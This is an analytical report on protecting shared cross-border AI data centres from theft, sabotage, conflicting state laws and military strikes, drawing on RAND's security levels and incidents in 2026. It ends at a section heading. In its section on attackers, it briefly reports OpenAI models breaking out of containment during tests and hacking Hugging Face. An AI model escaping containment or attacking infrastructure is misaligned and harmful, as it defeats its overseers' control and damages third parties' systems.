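# Securing shared AI compute through cooperation between governments and companies

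## What has to be protected, from whom, and by whom

Companies train and run advanced AI models in data centres, buildings that hold tens of thousands of specialised chips and the power and cooling equipment they need. Data centres cost so much that many AI companies rent computing power from others. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that some developers run their own sites, others have exclusive partnerships with the largest cloud companies, and the most advanced research happens at or with those cloud companies. These arrangements can cross borders. Shared AI compute means AI chips and data centres whose owners, operators, users and locations are not all in the same country.

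The security of shared compute depends on four parties. The developer trains the model and is responsible for it. The operator runs the data centre, and may be the same company. The host state is the country where the data centre is located. The supplier state sets the export rules on who may receive the chips or the models, and for the most advanced chips it is usually the United States. Any of them can undo the work of the others. A careful developer can still lose its model through a careless operator, and neither company can do much about a host government that wants access to the data centre.

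### Three kinds of shared compute

The first kind is the company data centre abroad. At the Stargate UAE campus in Abu Dhabi, which its partners announced in 2025, the Emirati firm G42 builds the site, OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, and the American government controls the chips through export rules. All four parties are involved and identifiable, so they can at least negotiate conditions.

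States also buy machines together. The European Union and participating countries fund supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, and each machine is located in one country but serves researchers from many. The governments that own these machines have their own security agencies, but no single government can set the rules for staff, visitors and users.

In the third kind, a customer in one country rents cloud capacity in another. This is the hardest kind to monitor because only data crosses the border. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had almost certainly trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. He said the chips had either been smuggled into China or were in Thailand, where Moonshot used them remotely. Customs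 officers might catch smuggled chips, but only the operator of the Thai data centre is well placed to notice who is logging in.

### What an attacker would gain

Chips are the most obvious asset to protect, because they are scarce and whoever has them can train and run models. According to Transformer, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek told investors, in comments that leaked in July 2026, that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model but that Huawei could supply only 16,000. A buyer that short of chips has good reason to try diversion, which means moving chips, or remote access to them, to a user or place that the supplier state has not approved.

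Criminals also steal capacity, a few hours at a time. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports on "LLMjacking", in which hackers take over a company's paid access to AI models and resell it. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in one day, and some victims lost $1 million in total before they cut the intruders off.

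Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and they are worth more than anything else on the machines. According to RAND (2024), the American research organisation whose report on securing weights shaped most later work, this is because they are the product of costly computing power, data and research. The computing used for training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a finished model cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief can also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. Defenders have one advantage, which is that the weights of a leading model run to terabytes, so copying them takes time and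 creates noticeable network traffic.

Algorithmic secrets, meaning a model's design and the methods for training it, are less bulky than its weights. RAND points out that an engineer can carry an architecture out of the building in their head, and that many more people need to know it than need to read the weights. A rival who learns these secrets still has to buy the computing power, but saves research time. Companies also lose secrets by accident, in ways that guards at a data centre would not prevent. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, reports that Anthropic leaked some 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, through a packaging error in March 2026.

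Training data matters less to a would-be copier, since developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from brokers who will sell to others. But when the data belongs to customers and contains personal records, its theft exposes private information. An intruder who can alter training data may also plant faults in the next model trained on it.

The last asset to protect is continuous service, which an attacker can disrupt by stopping the machines without stealing anything. The aim would be coercion or military advantage. Heim and colleagues warn that an attack on a large deployment could shut down dozens of critical services across a country at once. The threat is no longer theoretical, since strikes hit working data centres in 2026.

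### The attackers

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories, and most have already worked against a real target. They range from a doctored $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a device, to bribery, extortion and getting the attacker's own candidate hired, to an armed break-in or a military takeover of the site. A strong defense against one method does not make up for a weak defense against another, because the attacker chooses which to use.

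Criminals want money and mostly choose easy targets. Insiders are employees or contractors who already have access. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many things but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Sharing compute increases the number of insiders, because the developer, the operator and their suppliers each bring staff whom the others did not hire.

State intelligence services are more patient than both and operate at a larger scale. A former FBI director implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers, and leaked documents showed that American agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. These figures give little indication of how many hackers would target an AI company, but they show why defenders cannot judge the threat by the price of a single attack, because a state that has already built its tools spends very little to use them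 again. RAND's national security interviewees also said that most attacks of this class never become public, so any count of known cases is too low.

Armed forces can seize or destroy a site, and the threat may come from the state that hosts it. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign spy working in secret, but it acknowledges that a company will have a much harder time where the local intelligence service is used to acting against firms on its own soil. That caveat matters a great deal for a data centre abroad, because the host state's officers can arrive with a warrant.

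The AI system itself is a newer attacker. Transformer reported that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of containment during internal tests and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda built on interviews with more than 20 specialists, counts threat modelling for attacks by AI systems on the infrastructure that hosts them among the most cost-effective work in the field. RAND's 2024 analysis treats the model as the thing to steal, so it doesn't cover this risk.

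### RAND's five security levels

To let companies and governments talk about the same thing, RAND defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system can withstand.

- SL1: the system can probably stop amateurs, including skilled hackers who spray attacks at everyone and wait for a hit.
- SL2: it can probably stop most professionals who act opportunistically, with moderate effort or without a particular target.
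- SL3: it can probably stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, a group in which RAND also puts terrorist organisations and industrial spies.
- SL4: it can probably stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, of a kind that the top states can mount more than a hundred times a year.
- SL5: one could plausibly claim that it stops most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

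The wording is deliberately weaker for the top levels. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not be achieved at the time and expected that a company would need help from the national security community to reach it. The controls behind each level can take years to build. The experts behind the scale largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A rating of SL4 or SL5 therefore rests on much-disputed expert judgement and is less like a measurement than the numbering suggests.

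RAND also designed the scale around the theft of model weights. A site could score well and still shut down if someone cut its power or hit it with a missile, so the parties need a different measure for continuous service.

In December 2026, two unnamed people told the Financial Times that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). If that is right, both companies can more or less withstand ordinary criminals but cannot count on withstanding a capable state. The sourcing is thin, but neither company disputed the rating in the replies that ProtoThema relays. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats needed more investment and called the protection of the most powerful models a matter of national security. OpenAI said that model security was among its main priorities and that it used several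 layers of protection.

### The public record on theft

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the broadest independent account of the industry's defences, had advisers from more than 30 countries. It finds that security varies across the industry and may not be enough against sophisticated attackers. Some developers have committed to protecting their model weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. Research suggests that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, though as of December 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights.

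Even without a confirmed theft, models have been lost through leaks. RAND had already noted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered: a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

The statement of December 2025 now needs a qualification, because criminals broke into Fireworks AI twice in October 2026. The Californian company runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. In the first breach, the intruders used the company's internal credentials to reach customer accounts and in some cases accessed datasets and partially built AI models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg. In the second, they came through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development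 machines. The Russian business outlet Инк writes that Fireworks lists model weights among the compromised data, but Greig's account of the same notice mentions datasets and "other AI-related data" without naming weights.

Criminals have now likely stolen some model weights, and the victim has likely said so, though the evidence is second-hand. The theft was probably much less alarming than the one RAND had in mind, because Fireworks mainly serves open-weight models, which anyone can download. The valuable weights would be those that customers had adapted for themselves. No one has publicly confirmed that the weights of a leading closed model were stolen. That is reassuring only to the extent that victims notice thefts and disclose them, and RAND's interviewees would advise caution about assuming either.

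Rivals can also take much of a model's value without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency CISA warned that six China-based firms had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The OECD's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026) lists Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot among the accused.

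Weights are still worth guarding, even though customers can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. Distillation yields an imitation of uncertain quality, and Transformer observes that nobody knows how much of Kimi's ability came from copying and how much from its makers' own skill. Someone who steals the weights has the model itself. But the parties should not expect site security to prevent distillation, because even the best-protected data centre does nothing to stop a customer with an account from asking a long list of questions.

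### What each party can and cannot do

No single party has enough control or knowledge to defend all of these assets. Heim and colleagues show, for example, that an operator normally sees who pays and how heavily the hardware is used, and can probably infer whether a customer is training a large model or running one. But the operator cannot see what data went into the training, or which safety tests the customer ran, without access to the customer's code and data. States' legal powers vary by country, so the entries for them give the usual case.

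| Party | Controls | Knows | Cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights and code; which of its staff may touch them; how customers reach the model | What the model can do, and how much harm a stolen copy could cause | Guard a building that another company runs; obtain classified warnings; hold off a top-priority state operation |
| Operator | The building, hardware and network; staff on site; each customer's access | Who pays, how much computing they use and roughly what type of job it is | Learn the content of a job without the customer's code and data; check staff against intelligence files; repel an armed attack |
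| Host state | Police, courts and armed forces; permits; whatever its law lets it demand from the operator | Threats on its own territory; the records of local staff | Obtain advanced chips without the supplier state; convince outsiders that its own spies will stay out |
| Supplier state | Export licences and their conditions; sanctions | Intelligence on foreign hackers; who applied for which chips | Search, arrest or post guards on the host's territory; see remote use without the operator's records |

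One party often fills two of these roles. A cloud company that trains its own models is both developer and operator, so fewer outsiders have access. But this also means nobody outside the company is in a position to notice its mistakes.

### Who pays and who benefits

Companies have a strong motive to guard a product that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but they don't buy as much protection as they could because their own loss is only part of the damage from a theft. If a stolen model helped someone attack a hospital network or design a weapon, the victims would be people who never dealt with the developer. Bengio and colleagues write that developers internalise only some of the potential cost of the risks.

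Suppose a security measure costs $30 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion, this reduction saves it $20 million a year on average, so it would sensibly turn the measure down. If the same theft would cost everyone else a further $4 billion, the measure is worth $100 million a year to society as a whole. In general, a company will buy protection only if the price is below the drop in risk multiplied by its own loss. It will therefore turn down some measures that are worth buying for society, because their price is above that amount but below the drop in risk multiplied by everyone's loss.

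The gap may be small for defenses against criminals, because measures that stop a crime syndicate also protect a company's revenue and reputation. It widens at SL4 and SL5, where the measures are more expensive and also slow the work down. RAND's upper levels restrict who may use the weights and how, and its experts disagreed most about the controls that would hurt productivity. A company that accepts the delay while its competitors do not may fall behind them.

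When compute is shared, the losses from a breach are divided among even more parties. An operator that lets a developer's weights leak loses a contract and some reputation, while the developer loses sole control of its model. The host state, which wanted the investment, may lose very little. The Fireworks case involved several companies and no reported dispute between states, but it shows that a breach can harm people far removed from the company where it began. The second breach began at a cloud provider hired by Fireworks, which was itself a supplier to Uber. Uber's drivers had no say in how that provider ran its machines, but according to Инк, Uber warned almost 150,000 of them that thieves had their personal data. Инк also reports that an attacker used credentials from the breach to publish a malicious extension in the name of the programming tool Cursor.

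Governments have classified intelligence about who is planning what, which AI developers cannot see. They can investigate, arrest, prosecute and vet people, and they can credibly threaten another state with consequences, which no company can do. The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted for their agenda ranked a national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI assets as the top priority. The agenda also calls for public money for measures that companies cannot justify commercially, and for governments to share secret warnings with developers. Several of its authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services and stand to gain if governments take the advice. But Bengio and colleagues, whose report makes no policy recommendations, also conclude that private companies may lack the resources and information to protect themselves alone.

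Governments also have their own interests. An intelligence service that knows of a software flaw can warn the companies or keep the flaw for its own operations, but it cannot fully do both. A supplier state that pays to secure a site abroad is spending its taxpayers' money on another country's territory. A host state may want the data centre for prestige or industrial reasons and regard protecting the foreign developer's secrets as someone else's responsibility.

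## Deciding what may run abroad and who defends the site

Developers and governments have the most room to protect shared compute before construction starts, because they can still choose what will run where. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) treats that choice as the real policy question: which work may go to which country, and under what conditions. It names four risks to judge a site by, namely theft or sabotage, the host state's legal powers, long-term dependency and physical attack. Google.org, the charitable arm of a company that builds data centres abroad, funds the project, and the paper leaves a full method for comparing sites to later instalments. The parties can already put its questions into a working order:

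1. Sort the planned work into training, research inference, serving customers and storing weights.
2. Test the site against the four risks, separately for each kind of work.
3. Refuse the work that fails, or write down the conditions under which it would pass.
4. Settle who supplies each defence and who pays for it.
5. Name the events that reopen the decision, such as a war nearby, a new law or a change of owner.

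### Sorting the work

Training a leading model uses thousands of connected chips that constantly exchange results. Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* explains that the cabling between the chips is effectively part of the computer, so spreading them over several sites makes training slower for the same money. The whole cluster can be almost anywhere, though, because no customer is waiting for an answer. It also holds the most sensitive mix of assets, since the unfinished weights, training code and data are all in one place.

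Inference means running a trained model. Research inference is inference that developers run for their own purposes, such as testing a model before release or generating data for the next one. Brookings counts both training and research inference as part of developing frontier models. A government that bans only training at a foreign site would still allow research inference there, and the site could hold unreleased models and experimental results.

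The case for running AI work abroad is strongest for serving customers. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, puts the round-trip delay to users in South Asia at 25 to 40 milliseconds from the Gulf, compared with 150 to 200 from the American east coast. He thinks this difference decides whether a service feels instant. That is probably right for spoken conversation and short answers, but a user who waits several minutes for a model to finish a research task will not notice an extra tenth of a second. Some customers also need their data to stay in a particular country, whatever the delay. In either case the site needs a working copy of the model's weights, so serving customers is less sensitive than training only if the model itself is less sensitive.

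Spare copies of a model's weights protect a developer against fire and bombs, but each one is another copy that could be stolen. Storing them takes very little computing power and doesn't have to happen near users, so it makes sense to keep them in the countries the developer trusts most and to send a site abroad only the models it serves.

It is uncertain how computing will be divided between training and inference. Brookings cites a McKinsey projection that inference will use more energy than training from 2027, and a report in which the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI found the trend unclear. If McKinsey is right, a larger share of computing will have a good reason to be located near foreign users.

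### Testing the site against the four risks

Sites abroad face theft and sabotage from much the same attackers as sites at home, but different people hire and vet the staff and guard the site. A site passes if it can reach the security level that its most sensitive model needs. The choice of hardware also affects whether a site passes. Brookings notes that thieves can carry off and smuggle Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, while the Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal.

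The second risk is jurisdiction, because the host state's laws may let it force a company to disclose data or change how it runs the site. Brookings warns that even close allies have legal and intelligence systems that don't always match American interests.

Dependency builds up more slowly. If a large part of a developer's capacity sits in one country, that country's government can use it as leverage in an unrelated dispute, because moving out would take years and cost billions. Two useful measures of this risk are the share of the developer's total capacity that the site would hold and the number of months it would take to replace. The state supplying the chips has leverage too. *If Compute is the New Oil*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a bargain in which the United States needs Gulf energy and money to expand quickly, while the Gulf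 states need American chips. The supplier state has the most leverage before it delivers the chips. Afterwards it can withhold the next generation, but it can't easily take back those already installed.

Brookings treats physical attack separately from dependency because the host state cannot remove the threat by negotiating. Even a host that promises not to seize a data centre can't guarantee that nobody else will bomb it. Data centres are hard to hide, and an attacker can stop a whole cluster by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators, without damaging the chips. CSIS pointed to this danger before the Iran war, citing the 2019 drone strikes on two Saudi oil facilities that disrupted nearly half the country's production. Damage to cables can also cut customers off from an intact data centre. CSIS cited the cutting of four undersea cables in the Red Sea in 2024, which disrupted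 roughly a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East.

A good result on one of these tests shouldn't cancel a bad result on another. Nobody can undo the theft of weights, so a site that fails the theft test should not hold them, however cheap its electricity. But if the same work can run elsewhere, losing a building means losing money and time, which the parties can weigh against the savings.

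They should also weigh the drawbacks of keeping computing at home. Brookings reports that new American data centres can wait years for a grid connection in some parts of the country, and that some counties have stopped approving them, although the United States still connects new sites faster than most countries. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* cites experts who say that data centres in the United States could also be vulnerable to physical strikes and cyberattacks.

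### When two states' laws conflict

Lawful access is a state's legal power to make a company hand over data or change what it does. Two states can hold that power over the same machine. The host state has it because the building is in its territory, and the home state has it because the operator or developer is a company under its law. The two powers conflict when one state orders the company to do something the other forbids.

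The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities with the right legal order demand data from a cloud provider under US jurisdiction, wherever the provider stores it. Article 48 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation recognises a foreign order to transfer personal data only if the order rests on an international agreement, though other parts of the regulation may still permit the transfer. An American company with customer records in Frankfurt can therefore receive an American order that it cannot obey without risking a penalty in Europe. Article 48 would do little to protect model weights, which are not normally personal data.

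The worse case for model weights is an order from the host state. Suppose its security service orders the local operator to copy a model for inspection, while the export licence for the chips forbids access by anyone the supplier state has not approved. The local managers risk prosecution if they refuse, and the parent company risks sanctions if they comply. If the order is secret, the developer may never learn of it and so have no chance to contest it. Before choosing a site, the parties should therefore find out who could receive such an order, whether that person could physically carry it out, and whether the law would let them tell the developer.

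The second answer depends partly on engineering. If the developer encrypts its stored weights and keeps the keys with staff outside the host state, the local company can hand over only unreadable data when ordered to. The protection is weaker while the model is running, because the chips then need the weights in usable form.

Host governments can also limit their own powers. CSIS describes Emirati and Saudi proposals for "digital embassies", which would let foreign governments and firms keep data and systems under their own national law wherever the machines are. This could settle everyday conflicts, such as a police request for customer records. But the promise comes from the government whose powers it limits, and in a crisis that government still controls the roads, the power supply and the people on site. A developer therefore has good reason to keep customer data in a digital embassy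 if it already trusts the host country, but the arrangement does little to justify sending unreleased weights to a country it doesn't trust.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, and Iran answered with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states. It hit several sites, including data centres in the UAE and Bahrain run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into availability zones, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The UAE and Bahrain regions mostly did ordinary cloud work, some of it for banks, but they also ran Amazon's AI services. The strikes on them are the closest thing to a real test of an AI campus under attack.

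According to AWS's public event log, objects struck a data centre in one of its three UAE zones on 1 March and started a fire. The fire department shut off the power, including the backup generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn it back on. The other two zones kept running normally. About seventeen hours later, on 2 March local time, a second UAE zone lost power. AWS began investigating a fault in Bahrain within three minutes of the new one in the UAE.

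Losing the second zone was far worse than losing the first. Amazon's main storage service can survive the loss of one zone, and had done so the day before. With two zones down, customers struggled to read or write data, and nobody could start new machines anywhere in the UAE region. The control panel also failed when customers needed it to move their systems out of the region.

News reports disagree about what the drones hit. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AWS CEO Remains Bullish on Middle East Despite Drone Strikes* says they directly hit all three sites, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Soliman writes that they hit two data centres across both countries. AWS's statement of 2 March, which Fortune (2026) reported at the time, says that drones directly struck two facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon's account is the best available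 because its engineers inspected the buildings. Water from firefighting also ruined equipment that the explosions had not damaged.

The details of the later attacks are less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports a second strike on the Bahrain site a few weeks after the first, and a last one in early April. Atalan's *The Gulf’s AI Strategy Needs Resiliency* describes an April strike on Amazon's Bahrain operation and adds that shrapnel from an interception lightly damaged an Oracle building in Dubai. AWS confirms that a second Bahrain zone failed in April but does not say how. Its public log has no entries for the weeks of these attacks because it stopped posting public updates on 3 March and wrote to customers directly until 30 April.

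| Zone | When it failed | Cause, according to AWS | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, mec1-az2 | 1 March | Objects struck the data centre and started a fire | AWS cannot restore data held only here |
| UAE, mec1-az3 | 2 March | Loss of power, very probably from the second direct hit | Recovery work continues |
| UAE, mec1-az1 | Unclear; normal on 2 March | None given | Recovery work continues |
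| Bahrain, mes1-az2 | 2 March | Drone strike close by | AWS cannot restore data held only in Bahrain |
| Bahrain, a second zone | April | War damage, without details | As above |

Amazon's forecasts got steadily worse. On 1 March it expected to restore the first zone within hours, but by the next day it expected this to take at least a day. On 30 April it said repairs would take several months. In September it gave up on recovering part of the data, which *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports as permanently lost. Some UAE workloads never stopped, and the control panel was working again by 3 March. But in mid-November, more than eight months after the first strike, AWS still listed both regions as disrupted. The next update on Bahrain is due in early 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to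 Bahrain* (2026).

Customers who had copies elsewhere fared much better, and the permanent losses fell on those whose only copy was in the zones that failed. AWS told its Bahrain customers to move elsewhere after the first zone failed in March, and most did before the second failed in April. In an undated statement, Amazon said that a large number were already running their applications from other parts of the world.

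According to Brookings, Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards targeted the Bahrain facility because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) also reports that the Guards claimed an attack on an AWS building in Bahrain, and that Bahrain's Interior Ministry confirmed a fire at a company facility after an Iranian attack. Neither account establishes whether the site did any military work. For a developer choosing a location, whether the claim is true may matter less than that Iran made it, because state media later published a list of "enemy" infrastructure tied to American companies including Nvidia and Palantir.

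### Did the strikes discredit the Gulf?

Michael Deng, a Bloomberg analyst, told Axios that the bet on the Gulf as a major AI hub no longer looked like a good decision. Joe Dominguez, who runs the American power company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out. His company sells electricity in the United States and gains if data centres stay there, but his question is fair. Some customers had already started looking for alternatives. Atalan reports that Indian data centre companies received enquiries for up to 500 megawatts of capacity in a couple of weeks.

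Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* goes further and claims that no Western air defence can protect a site built near American bases. The article presents Iran's side of the argument, and it takes its facts from a Reuters report that describes a revised project still under construction.

Soliman argues that Iran's strikes were meant to frighten investors and failed. He thinks the reasons for building in the Gulf still hold: long-term state funding, cheap energy, and closeness to users in Asia and Africa. He points to Brookfield, an investment firm that confirmed its $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar, and to the UAE's ambassador in Washington, who said his country was "doubling down" on American technology.

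Since Soliman published in May, Amazon has admitted that it could not recover the Bahrain data, and Reuters reported in September that the UAE was redesigning its largest project. Anonymous sources in the report, which The Straits Times carried as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, said that the 5-gigawatt campus planned for a single 26-square-kilometre site would probably become a network of data centres across the country. They said that the first phase, the $30 billion Stargate UAE cluster, would go ahead with extra protection against air attack. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan, and G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

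So the strikes did not stop construction, but they seem to have made a single enormous campus much less attractive to build. Continued investment is also weaker evidence of safety than Soliman suggests. He notes that the Gulf states put up the capital in many of these deals, which greatly reduces the American companies' risk. The investment therefore shows that the host governments are willing to take on the financial risk, but it is poor evidence of how large the danger is.

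The answer also depends on the type of work. A service for customers in the region can run from several smaller sites, so it should still work fairly well after the redesign. A large training run suffers most from being spread across sites, and it has no users who need it to be in the Gulf. The reasons to put it there are money and plentiful power, and the power is less useful when it is divided among several sites.

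### Who can supply which defence

| Defence | What it does | Who can supply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersal | One hit stops only part of the work | Developer and operator; the host state provides land, power and permits | Slows large training runs; more sites to guard |
| Spare capacity | Work moves elsewhere after a hit | Developer, operator and customers | Idle chips are expensive; the spare site may be in range too |
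| Hardening | Limits the damage from blast, fire and water | Operator, perhaps with public money | Power lines and cooling are hard to bury |
| Counter-drone systems | Jam or shoot down drones near the site | Host state, or the operator with its permission | A long attack by many cheap drones can wear them down |
| Air defence | Intercepts missiles and drones over a wide area | Host state's armed forces, often with an ally's equipment | Some always get through |

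Companies can arrange most of the first three defences themselves. The last two involve jamming radio signals and firing weapons over a country's territory, which states rarely let private firms do. A developer using a foreign data centre therefore relies on the host state for those two.

Spare capacity has the best record so far because it saved most of Amazon's customers, but it has to be far enough away. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the usual recovery plans assumed the loss of a single zone, and that customers are responsible for their own remote backups. It calls the loss of the two UAE zones simultaneous, but AWS logged the losses most of a day apart, so an alert customer had some time to act.

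Atalan proposes that the Gulf states back one another up, with Saudi or Qatari capacity taking over if the UAE's goes down. This would help with a fire or an isolated attack. But in the war, the UAE and Bahrain were in trouble on the same morning because one enemy could reach both. Atalan also suggests holding reserves in places such as India, Singapore and selected European markets. This fits the evidence better, and AWS advised customers to recover their systems "ideally in Europe".

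Spare capacity is also more expensive for AI than for an ordinary website. A bank can keep a second copy of its records for little money, but a developer that keeps thousands of scarce chips idle in case of war loses the work they could have done. It can reduce this loss by running less urgent work on the reserve chips and stopping that work in an emergency. Replacing destroyed chips may be slow too, since Tom's Hardware expects shortages to make parts for Amazon's repairs hard to get.

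Existing sites have little hardening against attack. Atalan observes that AWS designed the physical security of its sites mainly to keep out intruders. The UAE is now considering blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, underground halls, and even sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. Brookings doubts that hardening can reliably withstand a long attack by cheap drones, or a strike on the power supply outside the walls. Hardening could still help against lesser damage. The first Bahrain zone failed because a drone landed nearby, and better protection against blast and water might have kept part of such a site running.

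Air defence did well in the war by ordinary standards. Soliman reports that by 6 May Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones, of which 150 missiles and 253 drones got through. He concludes that defending AI data centres is "eminently feasible". But about one drone in twenty got through, so if each drone in a volley of 20 independently has that chance, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one gets through. At Dominguez's price, the volley costs $100,000. These figures cover the whole war, and a data centre with its own defences might do better, but its planners should assume that something will eventually hit it.

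Soliman sets out two options for governments, which can defend data centres one by one or as part of the whole country. Interceptors around each site protect a small area well, and their price becomes part of the project's cost. A national shield protects everyone, but it costs more and may leave gaps if the government cannot afford enough of it. In a long war, a data centre under a national shield also competes with cities and air bases for a limited stock of interceptors, and the host government will decide who gets them. A developer should want to know what priority its site would have before signing.

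An ally can add equipment and troops, but they may attract fire. Two sources told Reuters that Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American forces and was attacked during the war. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map purportedly showing the campus and a warning that nothing stays hidden from them. The base might help forces defend the campus faster, but it also gives Iran another reason to target that part of Abu Dhabi.

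### Sharing the cost of hardening

Operators buy too little hardening, as they do protection against theft, because they suffer only part of the damage. Suppose, for illustration, that a site has a 2 per cent chance of being hit in any year, and that a hit would cost the operator $2 billion and the public $3 billion through harms such as failures in banks' systems and interrupted government services. Hardening costs $30 million a year and cuts the chance to 1 per cent.

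- The operator saves 1 per cent of $2 billion, or $20 million a year.
- The public saves 1 per cent of $3 billion, or $30 million a year.
- Together they save $50 million for a price of $30 million.

The operator won't pay $30 million to save $20 million. A government that paid the whole bill would only break even. Both come out ahead if they share the bill so that the operator pays less than $20 million and the government less than $30 million. If they split it in proportion to the savings, the operator would pay $12 million and the government $18 million.

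The result depends heavily on the chance of a strike, which nobody can measure well. With the other figures unchanged, hardening isn't worth its price to anyone if the yearly chance is below 1.2 per cent, and above 3 per cent the operator would buy it without help. Public money affects whether the site is hardened only between those two points, and the chance can rise from one to the other in the week a war starts. If the parties agreed in advance on each one's share of the cost and when to recalculate it, they would not have to argue about it during a war.

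The public losses also fall on more than one country. If the host state bears only $1 billion of the $3 billion, hardening saves it $10 million a year. Together, its saving and the operator's exactly equal the $30 million cost of hardening, so the two gain nothing by paying for it on their own. The other $20 million in savings goes to people elsewhere, such as customers in neighbouring countries, who benefit whether or not their governments contribute.

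## Choosing who takes part

Once the parties know what will run at a site and who pays for its defences, they must decide which other governments and companies to bring in. A larger group covers more of the world's AI compute and can detect more of the attackers. But every new member can leak secrets, block decisions or benefit from the protection without contributing to it.

### What each extra member adds

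The share of the world's AI computing capacity that an arrangement covers grows quickly with the first members and slowly after that. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of this capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. An arrangement that starts with the United States covers three quarters of the capacity with one government. Adding the whole EU brings in 27 more governments but only five more percentage points, and no arrangement can cover much more than 85 per cent without China. A small country can still matter, for instance because its factories make equipment that chip makers need.

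The danger of a leak keeps rising as a coalition shares a secret with more members. If each member holding the secret had a 2 per cent chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10 per cent with five members, 18 per cent with ten and 45 per cent with thirty. The real risk may be higher for large groups, since a coalition will probably admit its most careful members first.

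Large groups also find it harder to act. If every member must agree, and each has a 95 per cent chance of approving an urgent measure, a group of ten will approve it about 60 per cent of the time and a group of thirty about 21 per cent. Majority voting avoids this, but few governments will let others outvote them on their own secrets. A treaty's terms can also give a state a veto without a formal vote. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a treaty that could end only once a particular state had joined a shared development project, and notes that this would give the state considerable influence over how long the treaty lasted.

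Free-riding matters more when members cannot withhold the benefits of cooperation from states that do not do their share. Members can refuse these states chips, models and warnings. But if one country's police arrest a gang of hackers, every possible victim is safer, including those in states that gave no help.

Existing AI bodies have handled the trade-off between broad membership and strong rules in opposite ways. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a paper on a body that China proposed, contrasts clubs of like-minded states, which stay small to keep their rules strong, with universal bodies, which accept weak rules to include everyone. A universal body is poorly suited to sharing secrets, but it might be adequate for counting chips. The parties can avoid some of the trade-off by deciding membership separately for each thing they share, because a state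 that helps track chips does not need to see a model's weights.

### Four designs and a difficult host

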